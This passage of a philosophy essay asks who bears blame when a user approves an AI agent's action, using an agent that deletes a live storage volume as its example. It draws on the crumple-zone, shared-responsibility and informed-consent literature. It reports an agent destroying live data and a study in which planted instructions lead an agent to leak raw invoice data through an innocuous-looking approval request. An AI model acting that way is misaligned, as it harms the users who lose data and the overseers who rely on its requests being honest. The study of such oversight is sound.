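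*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) applies these ideas to AI agents. It objects to regulations that describe agents as deciding or understanding, because this language can shift blame onto something that cannot bear it. It proposes placing responsibility entirely on the people who configure an agent's operating limits, and holding firms liable without proof of fault (strict liability) so that they could not use the agent's reasoning as a defence. It also recommends relying on records that the surrounding infrastructure makes at the time rather than on the agent's later explanations. Such records would help in the rental firm's case if they showed what the agent had found and what the prompt displayed, as well as the click.

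At small firms, however, the proposal to put all responsibility on whoever configures the agent might return it to the user. At PocketOS, the user was also the deployer, and an employee who sets an agent's permissions is configuring it. The proposal also uses Elish's term for something different, since in her cases the blame falls on a real person who is easy to identify.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) gives a more useful rule. The people an organisation holds accountable must have both room for discretion and reason to fear punishment, and people in a moral crumple zone have only the second. By that standard, an employee who is given a yes button and a warning about consequences can be held accountable only if they also have a real decision to make.

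### A test for laundering

These arguments suggest that an approval step unfairly shifts blame onto the user when the company that designed or imposed it benefits from the user appearing to be in control, knows or should know that this control is weak, and cites the approval when harm occurs.

The gain can be commercial as well as legal. A developer may find an agent easier to sell if buyers believe it does nothing without their approval, or may save the cost of building an undo function. Almost every company gains in some way like this, so this part of the test rules out little by itself. It mainly explains why a company might leave a weak check in place.

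The second part matters most. Control is weak when the approver cannot find out what the action would do in the time available, or cannot realistically refuse. "Should know" matters because otherwise a company could protect itself by never looking. Rubel and colleagues argue similarly about Facebook, whose automated advertising system had offered advertisers anti-Semitic categories. They count what the company could have learned under reasonable conditions as well as what it knew. It is also getting harder for developers of coding agents to claim ignorance, now that Anthropic has cited tests in which human approvers did worse than its automatic check.

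The last part implies, perhaps oddly, that the same prompt can launder responsibility or not depending on what the company says afterwards. A developer that built a vague prompt and then admits it was vague has made a bad product but hasn't shifted the blame to anyone else. That seems right if the wrong in laundering is refusing to account for one's own part. A company can also shift the blame in advance, through terms that make users answerable for whatever they approve.

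The test only identifies when "the user approved it" is an evasion. Whether a company passes or fails, both it and the approver may still be to blame.

### What the critics can concede

Defenders of approval steps can reply that the operators in these cases did make mistakes. Elish agrees, writing that the operators' actions "without a doubt" led to the accident at Three Mile Island and made it worse, and that the pilots of Flight 447 should have had the knowledge and the time to recover. Critics can accept this and keep most of their argument, because they object to how much of the blame operators get and to who else is overlooked. But they can't claim that the person at the controls is only ever a scapegoat. An employee who could have opened volume 7 in ten seconds and didn't bother has done something wrong, however bad the prompt was.

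A designer's bad motive doesn't excuse the approver either. Suppose a developer adds a confirmation step only because its lawyers asked for one, but designs it very well, so that it displays the customers' names and tomorrow's collection times. An employee who clicks yes because it is nearly lunchtime can't defend the click by pointing out that the lawyers were cynical. Critics should accept this completely, since laundering is a charge against the company. Rubel and colleagues make the corresponding point about Facebook. The users who supplied its anti-Semitic categories acted wrongly, but we can infer little from that about what Facebook was responsible for. Motive also matters less than the word "laundering" suggests, since a well-meaning designer can build a moral crumple zone too.

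The most serious objection to this view is that some approval steps do stop harm. Crane asked for a confirmation step after the PocketOS deletion, and it is hard to argue that he was asking for a way to be blamed. Elish can accept this objection, and she notes that automation has on the whole made flying much safer. Ben Green's demand for evidence also allows for checks that work. The objection is a problem only for the claim that approval steps exist mostly to shift blame. That claim is about approval steps in general, and accidents chosen because they went badly cannot establish it. How often approvers catch dangerous actions is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of prompts.

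An approval step that usually works can still, in a particular case, shift blame onto someone who had no real control. An employee may be good at spotting a suspicious payment but very bad at judging a storage volume from its number. If the developer cites the payments as proof that approval works and then blames the employee for the volume, the developer is ignoring that the check was much weaker for volumes.

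### Two prompts for volume 7

Suppose the agent has checked the account and recorded that a program wrote to volume 7 that morning. The prompt omits this and reads "Delete unused volume 7?", with the options yes, no and "always allow". It is the employee's thirtieth such prompt that day. The developer advertises that users stay in control, though its own trials have shown that people nearly always click yes to prompts like this one. When the rental firm complains about the lost bookings, the developer sends a log showing when the employee clicked but doesn't mention what the agent had found. This design fails the test on every count. The employee may still have been careless, but the developer is using that carelessness to avoid explaining why its agent described an active volume as unused.

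Now suppose that the agent deletes test data without asking, because anyone can restore it for 48 hours, and asks for approval only before deleting storage that a live service is using. The prompt shows that the booking system wrote to volume 7 four minutes ago, that no separate backup exists and that the deletion would be final. To go ahead, the employee must type the volume's name. The developer has tested the prompt on users with dangerous deletions mixed in, and most of them refused those. If the employee types the name anyway, the developer can fairly cite that approval. The developer still benefits from having the user in control, but the control is real, so the design passes. The developer would also have to explain why its agent proposed deleting a live volume, and the approval log alone would not excuse that proposal.

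The rental firm could still misuse a prompt that the developer designed well. It might give the job to a trainee who isn't allowed to open the volumes, tell them to clear the list by noon, and mention that the last person who delayed things with questions is no longer there. The prompt is accurate, but the trainee has no realistic way to refuse. If the firm then tells its customers that a junior member of staff approved the deletion, it is using that approval to hide its own responsibility.

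## The view that responsibility is shared and not transferred

On the view that responsibility is shared, an employee who approves the deletion of volume 7 may well become responsible for it, but nobody else becomes less responsible as a result. A firm that tells its customers that a junior employee approved the deletion is assuming, though it seldom says so, that the more the employee is to blame, the less the firm can be. The shared view rejects this assumption and treats blame like lateness, since five people can each be an hour late for the same meeting without any of them being less late because the others were.

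Blomberg offers the most detailed argument for this view. He makes it with two imaginary murders, and software does not come into it.

### Testimony and Lone Killer

In the case Lone Killer, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tracks Mouzone down and aims a handgun at him, knowing that if he pulls the trigger, Mouzone will die with probability 0.8. He pulls it, and Mouzone dies.

In Testimony, Stringer has the same aim but pursues it by sharing information. Mouzone once murdered the beloved of Omar, an armed robber. Omar thinks the death was an accidental fall from a balcony. Stringer knows Omar well. If Omar learns the truth, there is again a 0.8 probability that he will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed, so Stringer tells him. Omar wants revenge, though he could resist the desire, and he freely decides to shoot Mouzone dead.

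Many people would call Stringer a murderer in the first case and something less in the second. Blomberg argues that Stringer can be equally to blame for the killing in both. The killing is equally likely in each case, which removes one ordinary reason for treating them differently, that people are less reliable than guns. If Stringer is a bad shot, talking to Omar may even be more reliable.

The argument starts with what Blomberg calls basic responsibility, which is responsibility for things a person controls directly, such as a decision or the movement of a finger. On his account, a person has this responsibility if they act freely, know what they are doing, understand its moral significance, can feel and understand moral emotions such as guilt, and have motives that are their own and not the product of manipulation. To be blameworthy, they must also have done something wrong that shows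 ill will, indifference or a lack of concern.

Nobody controls a death in this direct way. A passing bird could still stop the bullet after Stringer has bent his finger, so his responsibility for the death is nonbasic and depends on causation. If someone is responsible for an act, and the act causes an outcome in roughly the way they intended and foresaw, they are also responsible for the outcome. Blomberg adds a matching principle for blame.

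Both principles apply equally to the two cases, which is why he calls this the symmetry argument. In Lone Killer the basic act is bending a finger, and in Testimony it is moving the lips, tongue and vocal cords. Stringer does each freely and out of malice, and each causes Mouzone's death as he planned. He is therefore "fully (but not necessarily solely)" blameworthy for the killing in both cases. "Fully" means that he has no excuse and his blame is in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw. In Testimony, Omar is fully blameworthy as well, and Stringer may have committed an extra wrong by making him a murderer.

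The argument assumes that people can be to blame for results that depend partly on luck, which some philosophers deny. They would say that an employee whose careless approval leads to the loss of the bookings is no more to blame than a colleague who is just as careless about a volume that turns out to be empty. Blomberg doesn't try to refute them, but he points out that Stringer could still be equally to blame in both murder cases on their view, because he would be to blame only for trying to kill Mouzone, which he does in both.

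### Objections from free will, agency, control and law

Blomberg rejects the objection that nothing Stringer said can have caused Omar's decision if it was really up to Omar. Blomberg argues that this would make ordinary conversation mysterious, since people constantly ask for directions and then freely follow them. A cause can also leave the result up to somebody else. Suppose Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. Omar can decide whether the poison kills, but if he withholds the antidote, Stringer's poison is still a cause of the death. Similarly, an employee with a veto can stop what somebody else has started, but if they don't, the person who started it is still involved.

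A second objection grants that Stringer is responsible for the outcome that Omar kills someone, but says that only Omar is responsible for the killing itself. Stringer's responsibility would then be second-class, like that of a drunk driver who had lost control by the time of the crash and is responsible only because he chose to drink. Blomberg thinks the driver's responsibility seems second-class because he was reckless. If he had got drunk in order to run people over, nobody would think it second-class. We do distinguish between "you did this" and "this is your fault", but the second usually implies carelessness. Blomberg imagines that Mouzone has a bodyguard, Lamar, who falls asleep at his post. Mouzone's death is Lamar's fault, although Lamar didn't kill him. A user who approves an AI agent's action without looking at it is a lot like Lamar.

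The third objection concerns control. A gun works much the same way when conditions change slightly, but Omar might have gone home if he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house. Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Marius Usher think the connection between Stringer's act and the death is therefore too fragile to make Stringer the killer. Blomberg answers that some people are very predictable, and that a fragile connection need not excuse anyone. Someone who kills with an absurdly complicated chain of levers, marbles and candles is still a murderer. For Blomberg, responsibility depends on whether the person can foresee and intend the path from their act to the death.

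This seems right about Stringer, but it makes the argument depend heavily on foresight, and Stringer has unusually good foresight. A developer knows almost nothing about any particular user, and at best knows how users behave on average, such as how many click yes to a given prompt.

The last objection is that Stringer would escape conviction in Testimony under every legal system Blomberg knows of. The law generally treats a later person's free and informed act as breaking the link between the earlier person and the result. Blomberg allows that this may be good policy, since courts judge after the event and can rarely establish what someone like Stringer foresaw, but a lack of evidence doesn't make him innocent.

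Blomberg then changes the story so that Omar's beloved died in a fall, and Stringer uses fabricated evidence to convince Omar that it was murder. In this version, called Deception, most people blame Stringer for the killing, and an American court could convict him of instigating it. Yet his intention and foresight are the same as when he told the truth. Only Omar's position has changed, since he has been tricked and may deserve less blame. Blomberg argues that how much Omar is to blame makes no difference to how much Stringer is. He rejects the "pie model", on which each wrong carries a fixed amount of blame to divide among the people responsible.

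### Blame without a fixed total

The wording "Delete unused volume 7?" misleads the employee, like the fabricated evidence in Deception, even if nobody intended to deceive. Because "unused" is false, the employee has a partial excuse. On the pie model, any reduction in the employee's blame would have to be added to the developer's. If blame is not a fixed total, the developer is to blame for the false description to whatever degree its own carelessness warrants. If a colleague had warned the employee about volume 7 and the employee had ignored the warning, the employee would be more to blame, but the developer's blame would stay the same.

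Suppose the prompt did include a line stating that the volume was in use, but a fault in the employee's screen hid that line. The employee sees the same words as in a badly written prompt, has the same reasons to check, and clicks yes. This time nobody at the developer has done anything wrong, but the employee is exactly as blameworthy as if somebody had. Companies can affect how much the employee is to blame by changing what the employee knows or can do, but not simply by being guilty too.

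Even if all this is right, perhaps neither the prompt nor the click was enough to destroy the bookings, so neither party is as responsible as a person who wiped the volume alone. But that would be equally true if the other cause were the faulty screen, so it doesn't support the idea that two guilty parties split the blame.

Adding an approval step can make a developer less blameworthy, because building a check that works is a way of taking care, and a careful developer is less at fault when something goes wrong. But the employee's approval adds nothing to that care, which the developer has already taken before the employee decides and would deserve credit for even if the employee refused.

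McMahan's *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency* discusses Frances Kamm's claim that when one person acts as another's vicarious agent, responsibility for the bad effects can in some conditions pass entirely to the principal. If she is right, the pie model's critics are wrong about at least some cases. But her claim would clear only someone acting for the user. A developer that decides what a prompt will show thousands of customers is not carrying out this employee's wishes when it leaves out what the agent found.

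### Whether guilt can be vicarious

Blomberg's conclusion appears to conflict with Joel Feinberg's well-known remark, which Blomberg quotes, that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt." Lewis (1948) made a stronger version of this claim earlier, in *Collective Responsibility*. He found it especially certain, as an ethical principle, that nobody can be responsible, in the properly ethical sense, for what another person does. Lewis was arguing against theologians who held that all human beings share in one another's sins. He feared that if everyone were implicated in everything, no one's conduct could be morally better or worse than anyone else's.

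Blomberg accepts Feinberg's remark and holds that one person cannot be to blame because of another's bad attitudes. Stringer and Omar are each blameworthy for the killing because of their own malice. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, the brutality counts only against Omar. People can therefore deserve very different amounts of blame for the same act, which answers much of Lewis's worry. The remaining disagreement is largely about luck. Lewis did not want outward results to affect our estimate of a person's moral worth, whereas Blomberg thinks we rightly blame people for what their acts bring about.

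Feinberg's point means that an employee who took all reasonable care is not to blame for the lost bookings, however badly the developer behaved. Nor is a developer to blame merely because its customer was lazy. People share the blame only if they were themselves at fault, so the word "shared" can be misleading, since it suggests that everyone connected with the deletion must be partly to blame.

### When nobody meant any harm

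Nobody in the rental firm's case resembles Stringer. The developer would much rather the bookings had survived. Blomberg's principles cover only outcomes that a person intended and foresaw, and he chose such cases because they support his thesis best. He suggests that someone can plausibly also bring about another person's wrongdoing recklessly, by knowingly running a bad risk, or negligently, by missing a risk they should have noticed. They would then be blameworthy for the wrongdoing, but less than fully. He argues for this much less than for his main thesis. He also sets aside cases in which the first person deliberately lets something happen by not acting, which limits how far his view applies to prompts, since many of their faults can be omissions.

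One of his footnotes discusses a closer match, an example from Holly Smith. A doctor negligently fails to tell a colleague about a new finding that the usual treatment for premature babies has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses the treatment, and it harms a baby. Smith holds the doctor to blame for the harm, and Blomberg adds that the doctor is equally to blame for the colleague's act of using the treatment.

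If the prompt for volume 7 omits the agent's record that the volume was in use, the developer is in the doctor's position and the employee is in the colleague's. If Blomberg is right about the doctor, the developer is to blame for the employee's approval as well as for the lost bookings. Being to blame for the approval undermines the developer's defence that the employee approved the deletion.

The developer's share of responsibility depends on what it knew. If its own trials showed that people approve nearly every prompt of this kind and it released the prompt anyway, it was reckless. If it ran no trials, it was probably negligent. If it tested the prompt thoroughly and fixed the problems it found, it may not be at fault. The developer can be at fault without knowing about volume 7, just as a driver who speeds past a school can be at fault without knowing which child might step into the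 road.

The employee's position is closer to Lone Killer than to Testimony, because the link between the click and the deletion is a program. The employee meant to delete volume 7, and it was deleted, so Blomberg's principle makes the employee responsible for the deletion without relying on his suggestion about carelessness. But as with authorisation, this doesn't extend to the lost bookings. The employee can be to blame for those only through carelessness, and therefore only partly.

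The developer and the employee may both be to blame for the same loss. How much each is to blame depends on their own conduct, and the two amounts don't have to add up to a fixed total. Both could be seriously to blame because they were very careless, but if both were only slightly careless, nobody is seriously to blame, even if the loss was serious. Many people find that hard to accept and may wonder whether the agent bears the rest of the blame.

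### The agent's own share

If a human assistant had picked out volume 7 and proposed deleting it, the assistant would be an obvious person to blame. When software does it, there may be no such person. The best-known argument that this leaves a gap in responsibility comes from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which considers machines that keep learning while in use.

Matthias argues that someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In both cases, responsibility goes with control, and control depends on being able to predict what the product will do. Matthias then imagines a lift that learns to adapt to the traffic in a tall building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an expensive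 meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

Matthias considers something like an approval step in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer, where a human expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismisses the idea because the program is meant for places that have no such expert. He also thinks people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do. An employee who sees only the number of a volume has part of that problem but, unlike a clinic without a pathologist, may be able to open the volume and look.

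In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that the programmers are not responsible if they warned that it might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to make choices they couldn't predict. The commander is not responsible either, because he didn't control its choice of target. Nor is the machine, because we can hold it responsible only if we can punish it, and to be punished it must be able to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to be responsible themselves. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

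Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects combat to become too fast for this. He also doubts that approval would be enough even before then. A fighter pilot may decide to fire because a computer has sorted the aircraft on the screen into friends and enemies. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the computer was wrong.

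The argument relies on Sparrow's premise that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Testimony is a counterexample. Omar is as autonomous as any adult, yet Stringer is to blame for what Omar does. If a person's autonomy doesn't excuse whoever prompted him to act, it is hard to see how a machine's lesser autonomy could excuse its developer.

Carelessness requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so it is possible even if, as a defender of the gap might say, Stringer could predict Omar but nobody can predict a learning machine. Sparrow himself accepts that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, and that the same might be true of a weapon that was merely unpredictable. A developer that gives an agent the power to delete storage can foresee that it will sometimes choose the wrong volume.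 Matthias also allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He calls this a different point, but it may matter more to the people harmed. In 2023, The Irish Times reported Matthias's view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

This reply doesn't remove every responsibility gap. Even if the developer tested its prompt, the firm set sensible limits and the employee checked the volume, the bookings might still be lost through a failure nobody could reasonably have expected, and then no one would be to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Such a gap is easier to accept when the harm is lost car bookings than when it is a massacre, but accidents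 that were nobody's fault happened long before software existed.

The question of who inherits the agent's share of the blame makes sense only on the pie model. The handgun in Lone Killer isn't responsible for anything, and nobody asks who inherits its share. Stringer is exactly as blameworthy there as in Testimony, where a responsible person takes the gun's place. If software can't be blamed, the developer and the user are each as blameworthy as their own conduct makes them. If some future system could be blamed, perhaps because it met Blomberg's five conditions, it would be blameworthy alongside them, as Omar is alongside Stringer, and their blame would stay the same. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever qualify.

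Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that the gap could also be filled by agreement, with a person of sufficiently high standing taking on "blank check" responsibility for what military robots do. An employee who chose "always allow" to stop an AI agent's questions was hardly offering to answer for everything the agent might delete, even though a standing approval can look like a small version of this agreement. If Feinberg is right, even people who sincerely offer to take responsibility can't make themselves guilty by promising, though they can promise to explain what happened or to pay for it.

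### Why the loss still has to be divided

Compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total. Suppose replacement cars and missed flights cost the rental firm's customers €9,000, and the firm, the developer and the cloud provider were all seriously at fault. All three can deserve serious blame, but if each paid €9,000, the customers would receive €27,000. The payments should add up to the loss, so the more one party pays, the less the others owe. This may be why the pie model seems so natural, since people often argue about fault to settle who will pay.

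If a contract made the rental firm bear the whole €9,000 because its employee clicked yes, the developer would still be as blameworthy as before. Lewis also separates liability from guilt. He accepts that the law may hold parents accountable for what their children do, or take action against a whole company, but he regards these as practical measures that do not make innocent people wicked.

One way to divide the €9,000 is by fault. Kelly argues in *Reparative Justice* (2018) that someone can be enough at fault to bear the costs of repair without being fully culpable, in the sense that would justify retributive feelings. The employee who carelessly approved the action may deserve very little anger, but it could still be fair for the employee, or more realistically the firm, to contribute.

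If nobody was at fault, the €9,000 loss can't be divided by fault, and the customers bear all of it unless someone else pays. Matthias notes that societies often spread the cost of such accidents through taxation and insurance. The rental firm and the developer can both buy insurance against an agent's mistakes, but the customers probably didn't know an agent was involved.

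## The view that only an informed and free approval counts

If blame depends on each person's own conduct, then how much blame the employee deserves for the lost bookings depends on what they knew and could have done when the prompt appeared. Some people go further and say that these facts also decide whether the click was a real approval. On this view, clicking yes is only evidence of a decision, and it carries moral weight only if the person understood what they were agreeing to and could have refused. Courts similarly ask whether a later person's act was free, deliberate and informed. People can accept this view in general and still find it hard to say how much understanding and freedom are enough.

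### Four conditions on the approver

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually exact version of this view. It argues that a person who supervises an AI system needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to reduce the system's risks. The paper is mainly about regulated systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but the conditions apply easily to volume 7.

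Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. The employee has it if clicking no prevents the volume from being deleted. They would lack it if the button did nothing, or if the agent responded to a refusal by finding another way to delete the volume. Sterz and colleagues call choices like these pseudo-options, and their examples include a broken stop button. An unattractive option is still a real one. The employee can still refuse even if the tidying job would then fail and they would have to restart it after lunch.

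Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each answer would lead to. The employee doesn't need to know how the cloud provider stores data, but they do need to know that the volume holds live bookings, or at least that nobody has checked what it holds. The prompt "Delete volume 7?" doesn't include either fact.

A person has self-control, in this sense, if they can decide on any of the available courses of action and then carry it out. Exhaustion can take away this ability, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Automation bias, the habit of trusting a system that is usually right, may also weaken it. Deciding quickly does not by itself weaken self-control. Someone who hits a stop button at the last moment to keep a factory robot from injuring a colleague has made a real decision, so an employee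 who answers a prompt in one second may have made one too.

Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, which here means wanting to prevent bad deletions. An employee whose manager has told them to halve the storage bill by Friday has a reason to let them through. Holding people to account can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may stop overruling it, and a firm encourages this when it demands a written reason for every refusal but not for approvals. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that more satisfying work could make good intentions likelier, though designers may be unable to stop someone with bad ones.

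Good intentions make an approver useful, but they aren't needed for responsibility. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. So an employee who knew what was on volume 7 and deleted it to spite the manager would be a poor safeguard but fully responsible, which seems right. On their account, several people can meet these conditions at once, so the employee's informed approval would not absolve the rental firm.

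The account handles carelessness less well. If the prompt links to a list of the volume's contents and the employee doesn't open it, they lack the relevant knowledge, so on a strict reading of the definition they are not responsible for the deletion. Anyone could then escape responsibility by not reading the information they were given. The condition has to cover what the approver could easily have found out as well as what they knew. Writers on medical consent have long worked on this problem.

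### The comparison with medical consent

A developer that presents an approval log is in much the same position as a hospital that presents a signed consent form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient's consent usually counts as sufficiently informed if the patient is competent, has received full disclosure, understands what was disclosed and agrees voluntarily.

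A doctor who describes a prognosis in Latin terms the patient can't follow has failed to disclose it, even if everything the doctor said was true. A prompt that displays a raw deletion command to someone who doesn't read commands has the same fault. Legal standards differ on what a doctor must mention. One requires what doctors conventionally mention, another what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and a third what this particular patient would. American and English courts have largely moved away from the conventional standard. That standard would be a bad one for agents too, since Wang and colleagues found that some products' prompts contain little more than "Allow this action?" A reasonable user would want to know that a live service depends on volume 7.

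Good disclosure doesn't guarantee understanding. Many people who join placebo-controlled trials don't understand that they might not receive the treatment being tested. An employee could likewise read that a volume is "attached to prod" without knowing that "prod" means production, the live service.

Coercion makes consent involuntary. Philosophers roughly define it as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they agree. Medical ethicists also distrust consent given out of a well-founded but unspoken fear, such as a patient's fear that their doctor will treat them worse if they decline to join the doctor's study. A trainee who has heard that the last person to ask questions was treated badly for it is in a similar position. But a lack of good alternatives doesn't by itself make a choice involuntary. A patient whose only chance of survival is a very unpleasant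 drug can still consent to taking it, so an employee can freely approve an action even if refusing would be a nuisance.

Medicine also has a version of standing approval. Bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving doctors blanket consent, yet since 2018 American regulations have let people who donate blood in a trial authorise its use in future trials without being asked each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a waiver is easier to accept if the person can take it back. "Always allow" is harder to accept on that basis, since few products let users narrow the permission later.

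The comparison is limited because a patient consents to a risk to their own body, while the employee can't consent for the customers. It still helps explain why a badly informed approval doesn't excuse the person who asked for it.

Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, explains this with a case from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut through the site is injured. Choosing that route doesn't by itself make the pedestrian responsible for the injury. It also matters whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took reasonable precautions and publicised the danger. Dougherty concludes that if you fail in a duty to help someone make a decision, and they decide as they do because of that failure, you can't use their decision to justify interfering with their person or property. So if the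 developer's prompt left out what the agent had found, and the employee clicked yes because of that, the developer can't answer the rental firm's complaint by saying that the firm's employee agreed.

An omission invalidates an approval only if the person approved because of it. An employee who approves everything unread would have approved a complete prompt too, so the omission doesn't explain the approval, although leaving the information out was still negligent. The duty to disclose covers only what whoever is asking could reasonably be expected to know. Dougherty compares a researcher who gives a patient a radium enema in 1900, when nobody knew the danger, with one who does it in 2000 without mentioning it. An agent that has already recorded activity on volume 7 and leaves it out of the prompt is like the later researcher. If the volume were encrypted, the agent could report only that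 it had been unable to look.

Dougherty's account also applies to the employee who ignored the link. If the person asking for consent has properly disclosed a fact and the other person chooses not to learn it, their ignorance doesn't invalidate their consent. A pedestrian who reads only the word "Warning" on a sign and walks on can't blame the officials for not knowing what the rest said. The same goes for an employee who ignores a short list of a volume's contents, though probably not for one who ignores forty pages of logs.

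A valid refusal requires less information than a valid approval. Dougherty imagines a medic who finds a refugee trapped under a damaged shelter and shares no language with them. The medic can offer by gesture to pull the refugee out, but cannot explain that this carries a 50% risk of paralysis or that engineers could do it safely later if the shelter holds. Dougherty argues that a thumbs-up is not valid consent, even though the medic has done everything possible to inform the refugee. A thumbs-down, however, may still make it harder to justify moving them. Similarly, an agent should stop when a confused employee says no, even though the same employee's yes would count for very little. This is a good reason to make refusing easier than approving, for example by letting the employee refuse with one click but requiring them to enter the volume's name to approve.

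### What a prompt can leave out

A prompt may show a command without its effect. An employee who sees "Delete volume 7?" learns which operation will run but not what the firm will lose.

An approval request may also show only one step of a sequence. Suppose the firm keeps identical copies of the bookings on volumes 6 and 7. The agent proposes deleting volume 6, correctly says that another copy exists, and the user approves. An hour later it proposes deleting volume 7, relying on a note from that morning which says that another copy exists. Either deletion would have been harmless by itself, but together they destroy the bookings.

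Or the prompt may contain only the agent's summary. If the agent has misunderstood the account, or hostile text has misled it, the summary will probably contain the same mistake. The employee is then checking the agent's work against the agent's own description of it, and a longer description wouldn't help much. The agent may also execute something different from what the prompt showed. The employee can't prevent this by being careful, and the approval doesn't cover what the agent did.

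Zhao and colleagues wanted their system to detect harmful sequences and refer them to a person. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied what that person should then see. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice lines into a file called report.csv. The agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request suggests a problem. But if the user approves, the auditor will receive the raw invoice lines, which the user wanted to withhold.

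Their alternative prompt quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action, taken from a record that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. It also shows the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps, with links to the evidence. In the invoice case, the prompt would show that the file was built from raw invoice lines and would go to the auditor. The user then judges whether that breaks the restriction.

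Hossain and colleagues tested this on 80 volunteers, who each used one of four prompts to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of all the steps in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
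| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. It is less certain that organising it around the consequence helped. After statistical adjustment, volunteers who saw the consequence-based prompt approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The two prompts did equally badly when the violation depended on a link across several steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. The volunteers also met far more unsafe requests than a real user would, which may have kept them alert. Every statement of consequences in the study was correct, so it is unknown how often people would catch a wrong one.

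These results make it hard to blame everyone equally for approving an unsafe request. Somebody who saw only a short description of report.csv could not have discovered the problem from the prompt, while somebody who saw the restriction beside a statement that the file contained raw invoice lines has much less excuse. Even with the best prompt, though, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so a well-informed user can still miss the problem.

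Asking a person may also be the wrong safeguard. Hossain and colleagues used the monitor behind their prompt to automatically block any action it classified as a violation or could not assess. For one agent, this cut the malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. Where software can block an action this reliably, a developer needs a good reason to rely on a person's approval instead.

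### Having options and knowing what they do

Even a well-informed approver needs options to choose from. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of options affects people's sense of responsibility. The 274 participants watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose from six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

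People with one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so having some choice mattered rather than the number of options. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups either. People who felt less responsible themselves did not hold the developer more responsible, and this is what we would expect if responsibility is shared.

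The one-action group was in a different position from someone at an approval step, although both could only accept or refuse a proposal. Refusing did nothing to save the drone, and people in that group refused in only about 3% of their decisions. The employee had two real options, because refusing to delete volume 7 would have saved the bookings. The experiment gives no reason to think that people with two real options feel less responsible than people with more.

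The study's main limitation is that it measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. The last crash shows the difference, because nobody could have prevented it, however many buttons they had. People with several actions may also have been thinking of crashes they had caused in earlier rounds, whereas those with only one had little chance to make a mistake. The participants were not drone operators, and they knew that no real drone was at risk. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to add pseudo-choices so that users keep feeling responsible.

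Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, studied what people do when they learn the possible consequences of a decision. Their 72 participants supervised a simulated firefighting robot. The robot scored each decision for moral sensitivity from zero to six, made the less sensitive ones itself and passed the rest to the participant, who could overrule this division. Each participant worked with two versions of the robot, one that passed on decisions scoring above 3.5 and a more independent one that passed on only those above 5. Some participants got no further explanation, some saw how much each factor had added to the score, and some saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

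Participants who saw the consequences overruled the robot more often and made more decisions themselves than expected if explanations made no difference (a residual of 3.85, where anything above about 2 is notable). With the more independent robot, this gap grew as the decisions became more sensitive. Overall, the link between the type of explanation and what people did was statistically clear but small (a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1).

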